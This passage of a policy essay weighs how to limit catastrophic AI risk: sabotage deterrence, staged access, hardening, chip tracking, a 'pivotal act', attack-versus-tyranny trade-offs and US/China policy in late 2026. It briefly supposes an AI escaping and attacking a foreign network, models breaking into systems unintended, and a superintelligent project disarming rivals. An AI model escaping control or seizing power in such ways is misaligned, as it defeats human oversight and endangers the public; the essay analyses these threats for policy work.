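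Sabotage may also fail, or only cause a delay. If each attempt to stop a project has an 80% chance of working, the chance of stopping three projects in a row is about 51%. If a developer keeps copies of its model at several sites, destroying one site delays the project but doesn't eliminate the model. Sabotage could also lead to escalation, because a government whose largest data centre has just lost power won't know whether the attack is over and may well sabotage the attacker's projects in return.

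Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to be secure enough to keep out terrorists, but think it implausible to keep out the most capable states. Deterrence by sabotage requires this middle level of security, because states can't sabotage a project they can't penetrate. The range of security that stops terrorists but not the most capable states is narrow, and it shrinks as AI gives small groups hacking skills that only states used to have.

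Threatening to attack data centres does little to deter hostile individuals and small groups, who may not have a large data centre or may not care about losing one. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that deterrence works only on rational actors. They don't intend the standoff to last for decades, but it would give governments some time to agree on inspections.

### Giving defenders a head start

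A developer can also let defenders use a dangerous new model before anyone else does, which makes premise 6 less likely to hold. In 2026, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities, and the public version refused advanced hacking requests. Staged access like this lets software companies look for flaws in their own products while most attackers are still using older models.

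The wait usually ends when an equally capable open-weight model appears, which is too soon for defenders whose equipment takes years to replace.

Developers also have to decide how many defenders to include. Suppose each organisation with access has a 0.1% chance of letting a malcontent use it. The chance of at least one leak is 39% with 500 organisations and over 99% with 5,000. A short list is safer but leaves out small water companies and most foreign hospitals, and lets a private firm decide who gets protection.

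Hardening software, buildings and health services is slower but permanent. Programmers can rewrite essential software in languages that rule out some common kinds of flaw. Owners of buildings can install air filters, which are central to Buterin's case for defence, and health services can stockpile protective equipment and keep vaccine factories ready. These measures don't require a treaty or knowledge of who the hostile holder is.

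If hardening stopped nine attacks in ten, it would cut every holder's hazard tenfold. The half-life of a balance among a hundred holders would then rise from seven years to about 70. Part of the spending would also pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime and disease. But people have to pay for hardening before the disaster, and they can prepare only for kinds of attack that somebody has foreseen, so a weapon that "we can't yet imagine", in Herd's phrase, might get past all of it.

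### Watching chips, factories and laboratories

Premise 4 requires that nobody notices a malcontent's preparations. A hidden project has to obtain chips, so Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced AI chips as they track enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that named the recipient, and owners would report every resale. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and use tamper-evident cameras between visits.

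Features built into chips could help by making them harder to smuggle. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a chip answers a computer at a known location within two thousandths of a second, it can't be more than about 200 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't speed it up, so they can't make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Singapore. Chips could also be designed to stop working unless the manufacturer regularly renewed their permission, or to connect only to chips on an approved list. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such features to reduce smuggling without ending it.

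Governments could watch for signs of a hidden project, such as bulk orders of robot gears, orders for dangerous DNA, or unexplained heat, though a small project might show none of them.

Better training methods gradually weaken any limit based on the number of chips. Suppose a government monitors every group of more than 750 chips, and training methods become three times as efficient each year. After four years, 750 chips can do what about 61,000 do today. To keep monitoring the same capability, the government would have to lower its threshold to nine chips.

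At that point monitoring starts to threaten privacy. Inspecting a few hundred data centres hardly affects ordinary people, but inspecting everyone with nine chips or a home laboratory would affect a great many. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes the extreme case, in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software alerts an officer when it detects suspicious behaviour. Even accurate software would flag mostly innocent people. If it monitored ten million holders, one of whom was planning an attack, and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, the police would investigate about 10,000 innocent people to find one attacker. A government could also use the system to crush its opponents.

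Some proposals would limit what monitoring reveals. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could inspect a data centre's code on site and report only whether the centre was keeping to its declared limits. This would protect secrets that a human inspector could not forget. The researchers call the idea speculative, and each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the AI. Bullock and colleagues recommend privacy-enhancing technologies and meaningful human oversight of AI inside government. Such safeguards work best while monitoring is confined to chips and factories, which reveal far less about people's private lives than cameras and messages do.

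### A pivotal act

A successful pivotal act would make premise 2 false and leave one holder, or one coalition, in charge. Forethought describes how, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to reach superintelligence might quickly automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop rival projects by sabotage, persuasion or force. Forethought calls this scenario speculative, and it depends on very fast progress in a single project.

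The risk of war is highest before the act, when others can still prevent it. Forethought warns that countries outside the project might bomb it, steal its model, or cut corners on safety to catch up. Hendrycks and colleagues argue against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence on similar grounds. They say satellites would easily find the site, and they don't expect China to wait for America to dictate terms.

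Whether that risk is worth taking depends heavily on the alternative. Suppose an attempt has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophic war and otherwise removes the danger for good. A balance among a hundred holders, each with a hazard of 0.1% a year, reaches the same 20% cumulative risk in about 2.2 years. With nine holders, it takes about 25 years. An attempt that would be reckless with nine holders could therefore seem prudent to people who expected a hundred. But they might be wrong about the hazard, and would find out only after starting a war.

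Forethought suggests several ways to make a dominant project less dangerous, without claiming they are best overall. It says governments rather than a company should lead the project, and there should be several of them so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. If the coalition included the whole chip supply chain, it would also have more power and fewer dangerous rivals. Its founding agreement should expire after a set number of years, as the first agreement of the international satellite organisation Intelsat did. Each member's voting power should be fixed in advance, so that a country can't increase its own by rapidly creating new citizens, including digital ones.

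Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to one of all countries. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. Such a coalition would presumably exclude China. Forethought wants outsiders to receive large benefits and credible assurances that the coalition will respect their sovereignty. But these assurances face the same commitment problem, because a coalition that will soon be able to defeat everyone else has no obvious way to prove it will keep its word.

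### The danger of having too few

Limiting the number of holders makes each more powerful. With only a few AGIs in the world, a president or general who gains control of one may need hardly any accomplices to seize a country. Herd warns that such a ruler might be difficult or impossible to remove.

Freedom could also disappear without a coup. Bullock and colleagues use the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which a society stays free only while the state and the public have roughly equal power. If only the government had AGI, it could monitor everyone and do without most of its taxpayers and soldiers. The public would then lose the leverage that forced earlier governments to grant rights.

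A sole ruler's mistakes are also harder to correct. The Soviet Union suppressed genetics for years because Stalin favoured the theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Scientists in other countries kept studying genetics, so Soviet biologists could later return to the field. If one holder had controlled all research, there might have been nobody left to show that the holder was wrong.

A simple model shows the trade-off between these dangers and the danger of attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each holder adds a 0.1% yearly risk of attack, and that the yearly risk of permanent tyranny is 2% divided by the number of holders.

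| Holders | Yearly risk of catastrophic attack | Yearly risk of permanent tyranny | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.02% | 10% |

If *h* is the hazard and *c* is the risk of tyranny with a single holder, the safest number of holders is √(*c*/*h*), or about 4.5 in this example. Someone who considers extinction much worse than tyranny would want fewer. If better defences cut *h* tenfold, the safest number rises to about 14. Unlike the other remedies, hardening therefore lets a society spread power more widely at the same level of risk.

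### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject nonproliferation as a general strategy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to reorganise around a new technology. They doubt that AI will gain overwhelming power just by becoming more intelligent, and expect people to remain in control.

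Critics of nonproliferation object that it would be very hard to enforce, since the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also argue that it would make society fragile. If everyone relied on a few approved AI companies, one security failure could affect everyone, and a country that had counted on keeping dangerous AI out of circulation would be unprepared when it leaked.

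They would put most defences where the harm occurs. A model asked to write a business email usually can't detect whether the sender is a fraudster, but an email service can check the sender and the links. Society should also prepare to limit damage and recover from it, and fund people who look for weaknesses. These measures shorten the defence time and lower the hazard, but they don't change the number of holders.

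Scott Alexander and other *AI 2027* writers replied that there is no reason for AI to stop near human level. They think automated research could produce vastly more capable systems before most businesses or regulators have adapted to the previous ones. If so, defences designed for today's fraud and hacking would do little against a weapon that a superhuman AI had just invented. Hendrycks and colleagues add that attackers have a strong advantage in biology and against critical infrastructure, so they think access to AI that can engineer weapons for such attacks must be restricted.

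Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for resilience assumes that adoption is slow, but organisations that take years to change, such as hospitals and water companies, will also be slow to install defences, while a malcontent can act without anyone's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that malcontents face practical obstacles too, as Aum Shinrikyo did, and that defences should be started early because they take so long to install.

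For the AI that exists now, the case for adapting to its spread is stronger than the case for restricting it. Anyone can already download models that attack weakly defended networks, and no treaty can recall the files. The case for adapting is much weaker for AGI that improves itself and runs factories, because one new weapon, used before anyone had thought of a defence, would be enough to defeat that strategy. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether such AI is coming, and a government that isn't sure has reason both to harden its defences and to restrict the most dangerous capabilities.

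### Policy in December 2026

The United States and China are far from the treaty Herd proposes, but they have begun to talk. In September 2026, they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

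Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In the more general Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination on safety and for AI to stay under human control. Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain AI at the summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

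The incident channel could reduce the risk that a holder attacks out of fear. If an American AI escaped and attacked a Chinese network, Washington could tell Beijing what had happened before Beijing concluded that the United States had ordered the attack. The channel would help only if each side believed the other's warnings, and it would not limit the number of holders.

The main new measure inside the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that six companies signed on 29 September. It is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers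 of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire the auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027.

The accord mainly concerns models that break into systems without anyone intending it. A malcontent's AI would be following instructions, so most of the accord's controls address a different danger. Checks on biological and chemical threats could still lower the hazard slightly by making rented models harder to misuse. The accord does not bind the Chinese companies that publish most of the leading open-weight models.

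Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes two further steps. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before their public release. The scheme could shorten the defence time if officials pass on what they find. In October, he created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report on AI's risks and opportunities due within 120 days.

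Export controls on chips are the strictest measure, and in some respects they got stricter in 2026. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) allowed certain advanced chips to go to China, but shipments of each product could not exceed half of what the seller shipped for use in the United States, and buyers had to screen their own customers. In May, the Commerce Department made clear that companies with a Chinese parent need a licence wherever they are, as the lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain.

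Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that rented access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). A rule issued on 16 November is meant to close this gap. Chip sellers now need a licence to supply any data centre that will give companies from China, Russia and some 20 other countries access to more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Most sales of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence.

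The controls may give defenders more time by slowing Chinese developers and so lengthening the lag before others get frontier capabilities. They do much less to stop a malcontent who already has a finished model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 750 of them could hold as many as 20 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and each copy can work on many tasks at once. The rule also depends on where a company is headquartered, so it would not affect a hostile group based in Canada.

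Chip controls may also make cooperation harder. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November rule, which came three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the rule to test the two countries' improved relationship. A government that wants to slow a rival and also sign a nonproliferation treaty with it has to persuade that rival that the controls are not simply a way to win.

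Rules on open-weight models would affect the number of holders most directly, and the United States has hardly any such rules. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the country had not blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation. Anthropic had meanwhile made distillation harder, for instance by preventing users from altering the record of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* reports that in November officials were discussing whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Disclosure might persuade an airline or a travel site to switch suppliers, but it wouldn't stop anyone from downloading a model.

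Hendrycks and colleagues propose a much narrower rule, an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. It would leave nearly all open-weight models alone and address the field where a single hostile person could do the most harm. It would have to take effect before anyone published such a model, because a ban could not undo the release.
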